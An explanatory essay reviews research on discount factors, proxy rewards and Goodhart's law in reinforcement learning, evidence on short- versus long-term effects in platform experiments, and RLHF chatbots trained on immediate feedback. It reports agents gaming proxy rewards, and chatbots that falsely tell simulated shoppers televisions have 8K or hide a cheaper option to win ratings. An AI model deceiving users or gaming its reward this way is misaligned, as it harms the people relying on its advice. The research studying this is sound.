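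When γ = 0.9, each lap gives a reward of −1 and then +0.9, so the total undiscounted reward of an agent that circles forever falls without limit, while finishing gives a total of −2. But from the first state, circling has a discounted value of −1 and finishing has −1.9, so the agent circles. The second reward always equals γ, so this happens whatever discount factor the designer chooses.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the environment changes along with the discount factor. If we fix the payback at 0.9, the agent stops circling once γ exceeds about 0.966. At 0.99, γ must exceed about 0.997. Every such loop has a threshold, which is higher when the agent loses less per lap, but no single discount factor is high enough for all of them.

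Yin, Wen and colleagues also bound how much total reward an agent can lose by training on discounted reward. One term in the bound is proportional to (1 − γ) times the length of the longest possible run, and more training does not reduce it. If the agent can loop forever, that length is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. This doesn't show that a loss will occur, so the evidence of harm comes from the constructed example. The researchers' simplest remedy is to set the reward for reaching the end to 2/γ, which makes finishing the better choice at every discount factor.

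### The case for a short horizon

Looking less far ahead can also help, because an agent must learn about the future from limited data. Denis adapts a bound from earlier work that shows the trade-off. Let γ* be a discount factor high enough for the real goal, γ the one used in training, and n the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state. If the largest reward is 1, then with high probability the loss is at most

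(γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + [2 / (1 − γ)²] × √(L / 2n),

where L is a logarithm that grows with the size of the problem. The first part is the price of looking less far ahead, and more data cannot reduce it. The second is the price of having little data, and it grows quickly with the horizon because errors about each step accumulate.

Suppose γ* = 0.99 and L = 10. Training with γ = 0.99 makes the first part zero and multiplies the square root by 20,000. Training with γ = 0.9 makes the first part 90 but multiplies the square root by only 200. The bound is therefore lower for the shorter horizon until the agent has tried each action in each state about 242,000 times. But the largest possible loss in this problem is 100, so a guarantee of a little over 90 is almost no guarantee. Denis also objects to bounds of this kind because many of them exceed the largest possible loss.

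*Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) compares discount factors on small tasks in which an agent has 12 steps to collect objects and is scored on its undiscounted total reward. In one task the agent had to accept a small penalty to reach a large reward, and high discount factors did best. In another, agents with high discount factors went for the large object first and ran out of time, while agents with low ones picked up the small object on the way and collected everything. In a third, wind pushed the agent off course 40% of the time, and intermediate discount factors did best.

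The second task shows what can go wrong when an agent plans for the wrong time horizon. The agent trained as if it could continue forever, but the score counted only 12 steps. A recommender could make the same mistake by planning five years ahead for a subscriber who will leave in a month.

But a short horizon is not always easier to learn. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, earlier theory suggests that a lower discount factor is likely to help when rewards are rare. Van Seijen and colleagues found that low discount factors could fail in a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the ends. They worked when the agent stored a separate estimate for each state, but failed when it shared estimates between neighbouring states, as large systems must. The theory concerns the effect of inaccurate estimates, whereas the experiment updated every action in every state on each pass, so it tested only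 how well the agent could represent what it learned.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A longer horizon doesn't help an agent whose reward is wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies one common way for a reward to be wrong. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that sees only the choice may conclude that the person wants vegetables for their own sake.

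The example has three states. In the common state, where nothing happens, the agent can try to move to an intermediate state, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step. From there the agent can stay or move on to the goal state, which gives a large reward M and then returns it to the common state. The agent's score is its undiscounted average reward per step over an endless run.

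Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends 100 steps in the common state on average, then one in the intermediate state and one in the goal state. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to move to the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

Now suppose the designer, wanting to encourage progress, gives a reward of 5 for each step in the intermediate state and leaves the other rewards unchanged. An agent that keeps moving receives 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while an agent that stays in the intermediate state receives 5 per step. The agent that maximises this proxy therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any intermediate reward above about 0.99 has the same effect.

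Marklund and colleagues describe such errors in general by distinguishing a state's reward from its value. The reward is what the agent gets in that state, and the value is how much better off the agent is for being there, counting everything that follows under the best policy. Here are both, with values measured relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
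| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 5 | 97.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |

The intermediate state has a negative reward but almost the same value as the goal, because the goal is one step away. A proxy "conflates" the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) × reward + β × value,

for some β above 0 and at most 1. They call β the degree of conflation. The proxy that pays 5 has a degree of about 0.06. In this example, any degree above about 0.02 is enough to make the agent stay in the intermediate state forever.

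Theorem 1 generalises this result. For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, the agent that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof assumes that M is above 9/β² and ε is below β/3. With β = 0.06, the goal reward would have to exceed 2,500, but 100 was enough here, so these conditions are stricter than necessary.

The conflation could come from how the reward is learned (Theorem 2). Designers often learn a reward by showing people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asking which they prefer. The usual method assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards inside each clip, but Marklund and colleagues assume that people also consider where each clip leads. Suppose each pair shows two single steps from the same starting state, and together the pairs link all the states. The reward at the starting state is the same in both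 clips, so it cancels and leaves only the difference in value between the two end states. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value plus a constant, which is a degree of conflation of 1.

In the example, the learned reward would be 97.1 for the intermediate state and 99.0 for the goal. The agent would then get 97.1 per step for staying put and about 1.9 for moving on. By Theorem 3, this happens for every ε whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 here. With longer clips, the method would learn a blend of reward and value instead.

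An agent that maximises an early reward can end up far from the goal because it cannot visit the highly rewarding states often, but can visit states of high value and low reward as often as it likes. A subscription service may have both kinds of state. Subscribers renew only once a month or once a year, but a well-timed notification can bring them back every few days without giving them anything they want.

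Marklund and colleagues recount a similar result from an experiment in which an agent learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward based on human judgements. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could reach the goal only once but could stay on the rung indefinitely. They also imagine an automated therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder, trained on a reward that credits each short spell in which a patient resists a compulsion. It might keep prompting short spells and never build up to the longer ones that would cure the patient and end the treatment.

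The therapist is hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a provider who noticed the behaviour would presumably fix it. They also note that Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem to later work. They say their definition is probably too strict for real systems, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value. The results also assume that the agent fully maximises the proxy, which few real systems do.

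### A bonus that does not change the best policy

Paying for progress is not always harmful, and it can speed up learning when the goal is far off. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do it without changing which policies are best. The designer assigns each state s a number φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the true reward, a bonus of

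γφ(s′) − φ(s).

The agent is paid for reaching a more promising state and charged for falling back. Over a run that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γφ(s₁), γ²φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps only γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀) remains, and γᵀφ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's value therefore changes by the same amount, −φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

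When the score is the average reward per step, as in the three-state example, the bonus is φ(s′) − φ(s). Suppose the potentials are 0 for the common state, 50 for the intermediate state and 100 for the goal. The agent gains 50 on reaching the intermediate state, gains another 50 on reaching the goal, and loses 100 on returning to the common state. These bonuses cancel over a full cycle, so moving on still earns 0.97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state brings no bonus and still earns −1. But the agent now gets a strong signal as soon as it leaves the common state.

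This also explains a result that seems to conflict with Theorem 2. Knox and colleagues (2024) noted that the best policies stay the same if the proxy is the "advantage" of each action, meaning how much worse it is than the best action available. The advantage is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus whose potential is the value (minus a constant for an average-reward score). In the example, staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of about −1.97 at every step, while each move in the best cycle has an advantage of 0. Using value as a potential therefore preserves the best policies, but using it as the reward can lead the agent far from the goal. Even the advantage has to be accurate, because agents performed poorly when trained on a learned reward that only approximated it.

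An ordinary engagement metric, such as weekly return, doesn't have the protective form. It credits a policy each time a subscriber comes back but deducts nothing when the subscriber lapses. In potential form, a service would credit the policy when a lapsed subscriber became active and deduct the credit if the subscriber lapsed again, so repeated lapsing and returning would earn nothing. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) made the same mistake when they rewarded an agent for steering a simulated bicycle closer to a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and the bicycle circled the goal.

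Engagement metrics also tend to replace the goal in the reward, whereas a potential-based bonus is added to the true reward. Without the true reward, the bonuses give every policy the same value, so they provide no guidance in the long run. Finally, the bonuses cancel only if the sum runs to the end. If a service adds up rewards for only seven days, the term γᵀφ(s_T) remains, and the agent is rewarded according to the designer's guess about how good each subscriber's state is on day seven.

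### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Most proxies are not potential-based, but they may still be good enough to use for a while. Suppose an agent in the three-state example trains on the proxy that gives a reward of 5 in the intermediate state. At first it chooses at random in both the common and intermediate states. It then learns to leave the common state, and later to stay in the intermediate one.

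| Chance of trying to leave the common state | Chance of moving on from the intermediate state | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.99 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 | −1.00 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the true reward nearly doubles and then collapses. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the pattern geometrically. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less, and we can treat that list of frequencies as a point in space. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, and the policies that never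 randomise sit at its corners. The value of a policy is the sum of its frequencies weighted by reward, so each reward corresponds to a fixed direction in which value increases fastest.

Suppose the proxy reward in a room increases to the north, and the true reward increases 60 degrees west of north. An agent that walks north gains 1 unit of proxy reward and half a unit of true reward per metre until it reaches a wall that runs 20 degrees north of east. Sliding east along the wall still gains 0.34 units of proxy reward per metre, but loses 0.64 units of true reward. If the true reward had increased only 10 degrees west of north, sliding the same way would have gained 0.17 units of it per metre.

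The true reward can therefore fall only after the agent meets a wall, and only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line straight into the wall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path, because the angle between the proxy and the line straight into the wall shrinks with each successive wall. As training continues, a smaller angle between the two rewards is therefore enough to make the true reward fall.

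Two rewards rank all policies the same way only if the angle between them is zero after removing the components that cannot affect any comparison of policies. Karwowski and colleagues show that these components are exactly the potential-based terms. A proxy that ranks every pair of policies correctly must therefore equal the true reward times a positive constant, plus a potential-based bonus.

In one study, researchers generated thousands of small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. In each they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They then trained on each proxy with increasing intensity. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger when the discount factor was higher, though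 that correlation was very weak (0.07). The number of states made no clear difference. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, and it doesn't estimate how often a recommender's metric would fail, because real designers don't choose proxies at random and real agents may have many more ways to exploit a flaw.

Their remedy is to stop training early. The designer sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Training stops when the proxy gain per metre, as a fraction of the steepest possible gain, drops below the sine of θ. In the imaginary room, this fraction is 0.34 along the wall. A designer who allows for 60 degrees has a cut-off of 0.87 and stops at the wall, while one who allows for only 10 degrees has a cut-off of 0.17 and continues. If the angle is no larger than θ, the true reward never falls, and it never fell under this rule in their experiments.

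Stopping early gave up an average of about 10% of the true reward in random networks, where the median loss was close to zero, and 44% in grids with a cliff edge, where some runs lost everything. These losses are unsurprising, since four in five runs would have had no fall to prevent and the rule stops training as soon as any reward within the allowed angle might decrease. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule only where avoiding a fall is essential. They also sketch an alternative in which the designer obtains a more accurate proxy whenever the rule would halt training, and they prove that this reaches the best policy if the proxies keep improving.

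Their environments had at most a few hundred states, but the pattern also appears in larger systems. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found the same rise and fall when they trained language models against a learned reward. The fall was gentler with larger reward models and more data. Laidlaw and colleagues later found the fall in simulations of traffic and blood glucose control.

The three-state example also shows that a proxy can be very close to the true reward and still lead to the worst outcome. Marklund and colleagues plot the shares of time the agent can spend in each state, which form a triangle. The agent can rarely reach the goal, so the triangle is almost flat, and a slight tilt in the reward moves the best point from one corner to another. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the proxy that gives a reward of 5 is only about 3 degrees away from the true reward. On this triangle, the early-stopping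 rule would stop training at the wall and keep most of the possible true reward if the designer allowed for an error of 3 degrees, but with an allowance of only 2 degrees, training would continue to the policy with a reward of −1.

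## How often do short-term and long-term effects disagree on online platforms?

Most of the failures in the last section happened in simulations and small constructed environments. To find out how often deployed systems fail in the same way, a company has to run a randomised experiment for months, which companies rarely do. In an August 2026 paper, Sigerson and colleagues report that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, and they cite a study of 13 organisations in which most experiments lasted two weeks or less. They know of at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or longer.

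The specialists at the workshop largely agreed that, in such tests, a change that raises usage in the first week normally still raises it months later. They often see effects grow or shrink, but they regard sign reversals, in which an early gain becomes a late loss or vice versa, as rare. They also think published work exaggerates the number of reversals, because reversals are more interesting to write about.

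### Evidence of agreement

The largest public comparison comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments on the company's personalisation algorithms. These had 1,098 "arms", each a new version tested on its own random group of members. For every arm, the researchers compared two decisions about whether to launch the new version, one based on its measured effect over 63 days and the other on a forecast from the first 14. The forecast was an autosurrogate, which uses early values of a metric to predict the later value of the same metric. Both decisions were to launch if the effect was positive and statistically significant, meaning too large to be plausibly due to chance. The two decisions agreed about 95% of the time.

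That percentage makes the forecast look better than it was, because about 79% of the two-month readings were not significant. Of the arms the forecast would have launched, 79% had a significant gain at two months, and these made up 65% of all arms with such a gain. These figures are consistent with about 10 arms in every 100 having a significant gain. In that case, the forecast would have launched 8 arms, 6 of them with a significant gain, and a manager who never launched anything would have agreed with the two-month decision about 90% of the time.

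The forecast erred mostly by missing improvements, and none of the arms it would have launched did significant harm at two months. Zhang and colleagues argue that a company can make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more experiments, since two-week tests free up far more capacity than that. The absence of harm is reassuring, but it rests on a small number of launches, fewer than 100 if the estimate above is right. If 2% of launches were really harmful, a sample of that size would still have about a one-in-six chance of containing no harmful ones.

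Microsoft researchers had reached a similar conclusion in 2012. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the Microsoft team looked for an experiment whose result was significant in one direction and later became significant in the other, and found none. This is a strict definition of a reversal because it excludes every case in which either result was too noisy to be significant.

Early and late effects have also agreed for much larger changes. Most big platforms order their feeds by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that a user will click, comment or otherwise react. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the report of an earlier workshop, collects experiments in which platforms removed this ranking for random groups of users. When Facebook tried a roughly chronological feed in 2018, time on the site was 3% lower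 after ten days and still falling. In 2020, a similar change lowered time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and a 2022 study found that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

Ranking by an early signal therefore brought people back, and on Twitter the effect lasted for years. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), an essay by a former platform data scientist, puts the long-run gain in daily users at 1% to 9%. It also reports that many ranking changes move short-term and long-term measures in the same direction.

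### Effects that change in size

Pinterest ran an experiment for more than a year on badges, the markers on an app's icon that draw attention to something new. Badges initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Projecting the initial gain forward would have overstated the benefit almost threefold, though launching badges was still the right decision.

Sigerson and colleagues say that novelty effects, where an effect changes size after the first few days, are common. The workshop's participants disagreed about whether these matter. One platform discards the first days of data to avoid them, while some participants thought they would seldom change a decision.

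Effects can also grow. In a YouTube experiment, more varied home-page recommendations raised the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the gain was still increasing after more than four months. According to the workshop's participants, a ranking change on social media may take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, a test that ends after 7 days detects only about 15% of it, and one that ends after 14 days detects 28%. A typical test can therefore easily miss a small but real improvement.

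Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google studied whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. The immediate effect of a change in advertising is large and varies with the season, so it can hide a small learned effect. Google therefore compared people who were seeing the same advertisements on the same day but had seen different ones before. In one design, users spent about three months on different versions, and then everyone went back to the old one. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. In the other, Google drew a new random group each day from users who otherwise saw the old version, showed them the new version for that day only, and compared them with people who had been seeing it for weeks.

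Hohnhold and colleagues plotted results for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, and the size and direction of the shift depended on the quality of the ads they had seen.

Using the second design, LinkedIn changed the minimum gap between two advertisements in its feed from the usual 6 to values between 3 and 9, with about a million members in each group (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019, *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*). Over three months, showing more advertisements raised revenue but reduced clicks per advertisement and interactions with the feed. Members who saw more advertisements also became gradually less likely to click on them, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Most of the slow effects had not levelled off when the three months ended.

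A small learned effect can nevertheless determine whether the total effect is positive or negative. Ad revenue is the number of ads shown, times clicks per ad, times the price per click. Suppose a platform shows 10% more ads and clicks per ad immediately fall by 4%. Revenue rises by 5.6%. If the total drop in clicks per ad reaches 10% some months later, revenue is 1% lower than without the change.

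Google's experience with smartphone ads may be an example of this. After its studies found strong learned effects on smartphones, the company cut the number of ads by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. They concede that short tests might support the idea that more ads bring more money, but call that idea misguided in the long run. They give no revenue figures, so outsiders cannot tell when the short-run conclusion became wrong or by how much.

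### The known reversals

In the best-documented case, Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports a 47-day experiment in early 2011 with 2.2 million users, half of whom received results from an older, weaker ranking algorithm. For the first three days, these users came back slightly more often than the others. Then their visits declined, and over the whole period they used Bing on 0.335% fewer days (4.500 against 4.515).

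The early rise occurred because people with worse results had to try harder. On the first day they typed about 2% more distinct queries per visit. The study also followed 5,134 users who first met a badly ranked page after the third week. These users issued more queries than a comparison group for six or seven days, and fewer after that. Their visits fell by about 5% at first and by as much as 20% later. They also began to use Bing for easier tasks, with searches for a known website rising from 42% to 52% of their queries.

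Whether the number of visits reversed depends on the definition of a reversal. Song and colleagues call the early rise significant in their discussion, but in their analysis the difference in visits became significant only after almost two weeks, when it was negative. By Microsoft's 2012 standard, this was not a reversal. Yet anyone judging the experiment by visits on the third day would have seen an increase, even though the engineers knew the change was bad.

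Facebook saw the opposite sequence when it sent a random group of users only the few notifications that a model predicted they would rate most highly. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog post that quotes the team's account, reports that these users visited less at first, slowly returned to the level of other users, and were using Facebook more by the end of the year-long experiment. The team thinks fewer interruptions led people to open the app more of their own accord. The account does not give the size of the change.

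Two further cases concern content quality. Facebook's ranking includes terms that push down clickbait and pages made mainly to carry advertisements. Cunningham and colleagues report that the company removed many of these terms for a random group of users. After one month, this group was more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than everyone else. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-like. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the group without the change.

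Sigerson and colleagues warn that the product keeps changing during many long experiments, and Facebook's ranking presumably changed a good deal during the two-year comparison. The late loss may therefore reflect the value of quality terms that engineers added or improved later, as well as the original ones.

Airbnb's reversals have to do with the timing of sales. The company tests pricing algorithms for about four months at a time, and it found that short-run and long-run effects can have opposite signs because of what Sigerson and colleagues call "lead-day bias." Lead time is the number of days between now and the night of the stay. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 nights are on sale six weeks ahead. The old algorithm sets the price at $100 and sells 40 of them in the first two weeks. A new algorithm sets the price at $120 and sells 30, so it brings in $3,600 in those two weeks,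 compared with $4,000 for the old one. Both algorithms then charge $100 and sell half of their remaining nights, which is 30 for the old one and 35 for the new one. The new algorithm ends with $7,100 in total and the old one with $7,000.

A pricing test can also give an estimate with the wrong sign when buyers in the two groups compete for the same goods, and running the test longer won't correct this error. *Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) studies this problem. Suppose a market has 100 rooms, and 150 people want one at $100 while 130 want one at $105. Raising the price for everyone still fills all the rooms and increases revenue by 5%. In an experiment, half of the buyers see each price, so 75 people want a room at $100 and 65 at $105. If the rooms go to these 140 people in random order, about 54 go to the first group and 46 to the second, and the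 higher price appears to reduce revenue by 9%. Johari and colleagues fitted their model to published estimates from Airbnb's markets and concluded that such errors may be common enough to worry practitioners.

### What the reversed changes have in common

Sigerson and colleagues name three areas where reversals are more likely: signals of content quality or relevance, pricing, and "hyper monetization", which means pressing online game players for money so hard that many leave.

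In the quality cases, the early measure rose because of something users came to dislike. People click on a misleading headline before they discover that the article is worthless. *Ranking by Engagement* compares this to selling apples only by how they look, which would fill shops with beautiful apples that have little taste. Poor search results and unwanted notifications similarly increase activity at first while users lose patience. YouTube found a related conflict between two measures in 2012, when it stopped optimising for clicks alone and gave weight to viewing time. Clicks fell in the short term, but more users stayed in the long term.

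This fits the pattern in the last section, where a policy that moves towards a proxy first gains on the true goal and later loses. Engagement ranking keeps more people on a platform than a chronological feed does. Its quality terms limit how far it optimizes for engagement, and when Facebook removed many of them, activity rose and later fell. The parallel is loose, because Facebook's users changed over time, which could happen without any further change to the ranking rule. But in both cases the losses appear when the system follows the early signal most closely.

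According to *Ranking by Engagement*, experiments often find that people stay longer on a platform that shows them more "sensitive" material, such as nudity, abuse and extreme partisan politics. Demoting this material tends to reduce usage in both the short and long term, so the effect does not reverse as it can with clickbait.

The evidence on heavy monetisation is thinner. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, covering about 10 million people. Visitors who had seen intrusive advertisements produced up to 6% less traffic, and the reduction lasted more than sixty days. The study's summary doesn't compare this loss with the money the advertisements earned. LinkedIn's extra advertisements, by contrast, still brought in more revenue after three months. For games, the workshop provides its participants' experience but no published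 case.

### Whether "rare" is the right word

The workshop's participants have seen far more experiments than anyone outside the companies, so their judgement deserves weight. But even if reversals are rare, a large platform could have many of them. If one experiment in a thousand reversed, a platform running 10,000 experiments a year would have ten reversals. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that there is little systematic public evidence about how effects develop.

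The experiments that run long enough to be informative are an unusual sample. Teams typically end an ordinary experiment early when its effect is very large, whether good or bad. Long holdouts, in which a random group stays on the old version for months or years, are expensive, so companies usually reserve them for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues point out that the long experiments therefore include fewer bad changes than good ones, and that anyone who learns from them has to assume that early measures are as reliable for bad changes as for good ones.

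Ordinary practice also hides reversals in both directions. Platforms seldom keep a change that causes an early loss for long enough to see a later gain. *Roiled by Election Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times report, describes an algorithm that Facebook trained to demote posts that users would consider "bad for the world". The algorithm worked, but people opened Facebook less often in early tests, and the team gave this as its reason for trying a different approach. Nobody knows whether those people would have come back after a year, as users did in the notification experiment. The notification team continued only because it had a hunch that satisfied users would eventually visit more.

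A change with an early gain has the opposite problem. The company launches it to everyone, leaving no comparison group that would show a late loss. The two cases in which usage first rose and then fell, at Bing and at Facebook, both came from experiments that deliberately made the product worse. Neither company would have found the loss through its normal process.

A permanent holdout can reveal such losses. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* explains that the company withholds a series of new features from some users, and that this has exposed cases in which changes that were each positive in their own experiment had a negative combined effect after some months. This doesn't prove that any single effect changed sign over time, because features can also interfere with each other. But a company that looked only at the individual experiments would have believed its product was improving.

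Two months may also be too short to show a reversal. The Netflix study's long-term outcome was the average over all 63 days, including the 14 days used for the forecast, and such an average reacts slowly to a reversal. Suppose a change immediately raises usage by 1%, but users gradually come to dislike it, which eventually lowers usage by 1.5%. Half of that loss occurs in the first 30 days, in line with the half-life that the workshop reported for social media.

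| Day | Effect on that day | Average effect since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | +0.59% | +0.78% |
| 63 | −0.15% | +0.29% |
| 180 | −0.48% | −0.14% |

The daily effect turns negative after about 48 days, but the 63-day average is still positive. In a study of this design, the two-week and two-month decisions would therefore agree, even though the change eventually lowers usage by 0.5%. Netflix's members may react faster than this, or their reaction may not change at all, so the example shows only that such a case is consistent with the 95% figure.

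Short experiments also over-represent heavy users, who are more likely to visit while the test is running. At LinkedIn, daily visitors quickly settled into new clicking habits, while less active members adapted slowly and showed the largest long-term effects. A two-week test therefore gives the least information about the people whose behaviour will change most.

Experiments that compare two groups of users can miss some long-term effects. Cunningham and colleagues note that the chronological-feed experiments measured effects on viewers, not on the people who make the posts. If clickbait drives away good writers, users in both groups will find less worth reading, so comparing the groups will not reveal the loss. *Ranking by Engagement* argues that Facebook lost many of its best creators by allowing copied material to spread, though this is the author's judgement and not an experimental result.

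The companies also decide what the public learns. Facebook's one-month figure comes from a leaked internal document, and its two-year result comes from a journalist's book. YouTube's figures come from an executive quoted in a business book. The Bing and LinkedIn papers describe their designs in detail but rescale or leave out some of the numbers. Outsiders can't calculate how often effects reverse without a list of all the long experiments platforms have run, and the published cases could equally well be a fair share of the total or most of it.

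Finally, nearly all of these results are based on usage. If a platform showed abusive material that kept people coming back for years, its short-term and long-term measures would agree. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes can alter how often users say they have encountered harassment, but that the effects on satisfaction or well-being are rarely large enough to measure in a typical experiment.

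Researchers can measure something closer to welfare when a long experiment already exists. Starting in 2013, Facebook showed no ads in the feeds of a random group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* reports that researchers later offered users money to deactivate their accounts, to measure how much they valued Facebook, and found no significant difference in that value between users with and without ads. The same method could be used on Facebook's other long-running groups, including the one that saw more clickbait for two years.

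## Does training chatbots on immediate feedback cost their users later?

Feeds and search engines learn mostly from behaviour, such as clicks and return visits, while developers train chatbots partly on people's opinions of the answers. People usually give those opinions as a conversation ends, before they have acted on the answers by, for example, buying a television, taking a course or having a difficult talk with a friend. The opinions therefore usually don't reflect how the advice turned out, even though they sound closer than behaviour to what users want.

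The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, turns these opinions into a reward. Evaluators see two replies, or two whole conversations, and pick the better one. Developers then fit a "reward model", which gives each conversation a score r, to predict these choices. The predicted chance that an evaluator prefers A to B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. When someone is going to act on the advice, the evaluator's choice is a forecast of how that will turn out. This forecast depends largely on what the chatbot has just told the evaluator, so training can raise the score by improving the advice or by making people too optimistic.

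### Rating the advice after the outcome

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a certain set has a 20% chance of having it. Buying the set is worth 1 to the shopper if it has 8K and −1 if it does not, so its expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Buying nothing is worth 0, so it is the better choice. If the chatbot convinces the shopper that the set is 95% certain to have 8K, the shopper's estimate rises to 0.9. This false assurance earns a higher rating on the spot than honest advice to buy nothing, but a lower one on average after delivery.

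Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this on chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each setting had ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. The chatbot helped a customer choose among three options, each with a price and eight features. It had information about all three options, but the customer had to ask for it. Some details were missing from that information, which encouraged guessing.

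Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The researchers defined the customer's "true utility" as follows:

- 0 if the customer chose nothing;
- −1 if the chosen option failed the requirement;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest option that met the requirement, divided by the price the customer paid.

A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 therefore gets a utility of 0.77.

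For each setting, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The large language model Llama-3.1-70B acted as both the customer and the evaluator. The chatbots were smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. At the end, the smaller chatbot in the shopping setting had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that failed their requirement, which was worse for them than buying nothing. In one example, the chatbot said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

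The result was worse when the chatbot kept generating new replies and receiving scores for them than when it learned from a fixed set of comparisons, which left utility at −0.51. The theory of proxy rewards would predict this, because the first method can search harder for replies that the evaluator overrates.

The researchers' alternative, "hindsight simulation", changes only when the conversations are judged. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A language model acting as a "world model" then simulates the outcome, for example whether the television has 8K, and the evaluator compares the conversations after seeing this outcome. The world model predicts the state of the world without access to the conversation. Its prediction may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot bias it in its own favour, so false claims no longer improve the chatbot's ratings.

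After training with hindsight, the same shopping chatbot reached a utility of 0.18, with an average rating of 0.41. When the researchers replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own small model, utility still reached 0.12, so the method still worked with less accurate simulations.

Liang and colleagues also bound the error from simulating only part of the future. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the estimated difference between two chatbots is off by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, where total value can't exceed 10, the error can be as large as 9 when N is 0, but only about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. An evaluator can judge advice about buying a television by simulating the user's first look at it after delivery. Advice about a marriage would need a much longer simulation, and the researchers acknowledge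 that a simple query to a world model may not capture such complex consequences.

A chatbot trained with partial hindsight can also learn to withhold useful information. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which a $950 model and a $770 model both had. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The evaluator could see that this purchase met the requirement, but not that a cheaper one would have too. Utility was 0.81, far better than for a wrong purchase.

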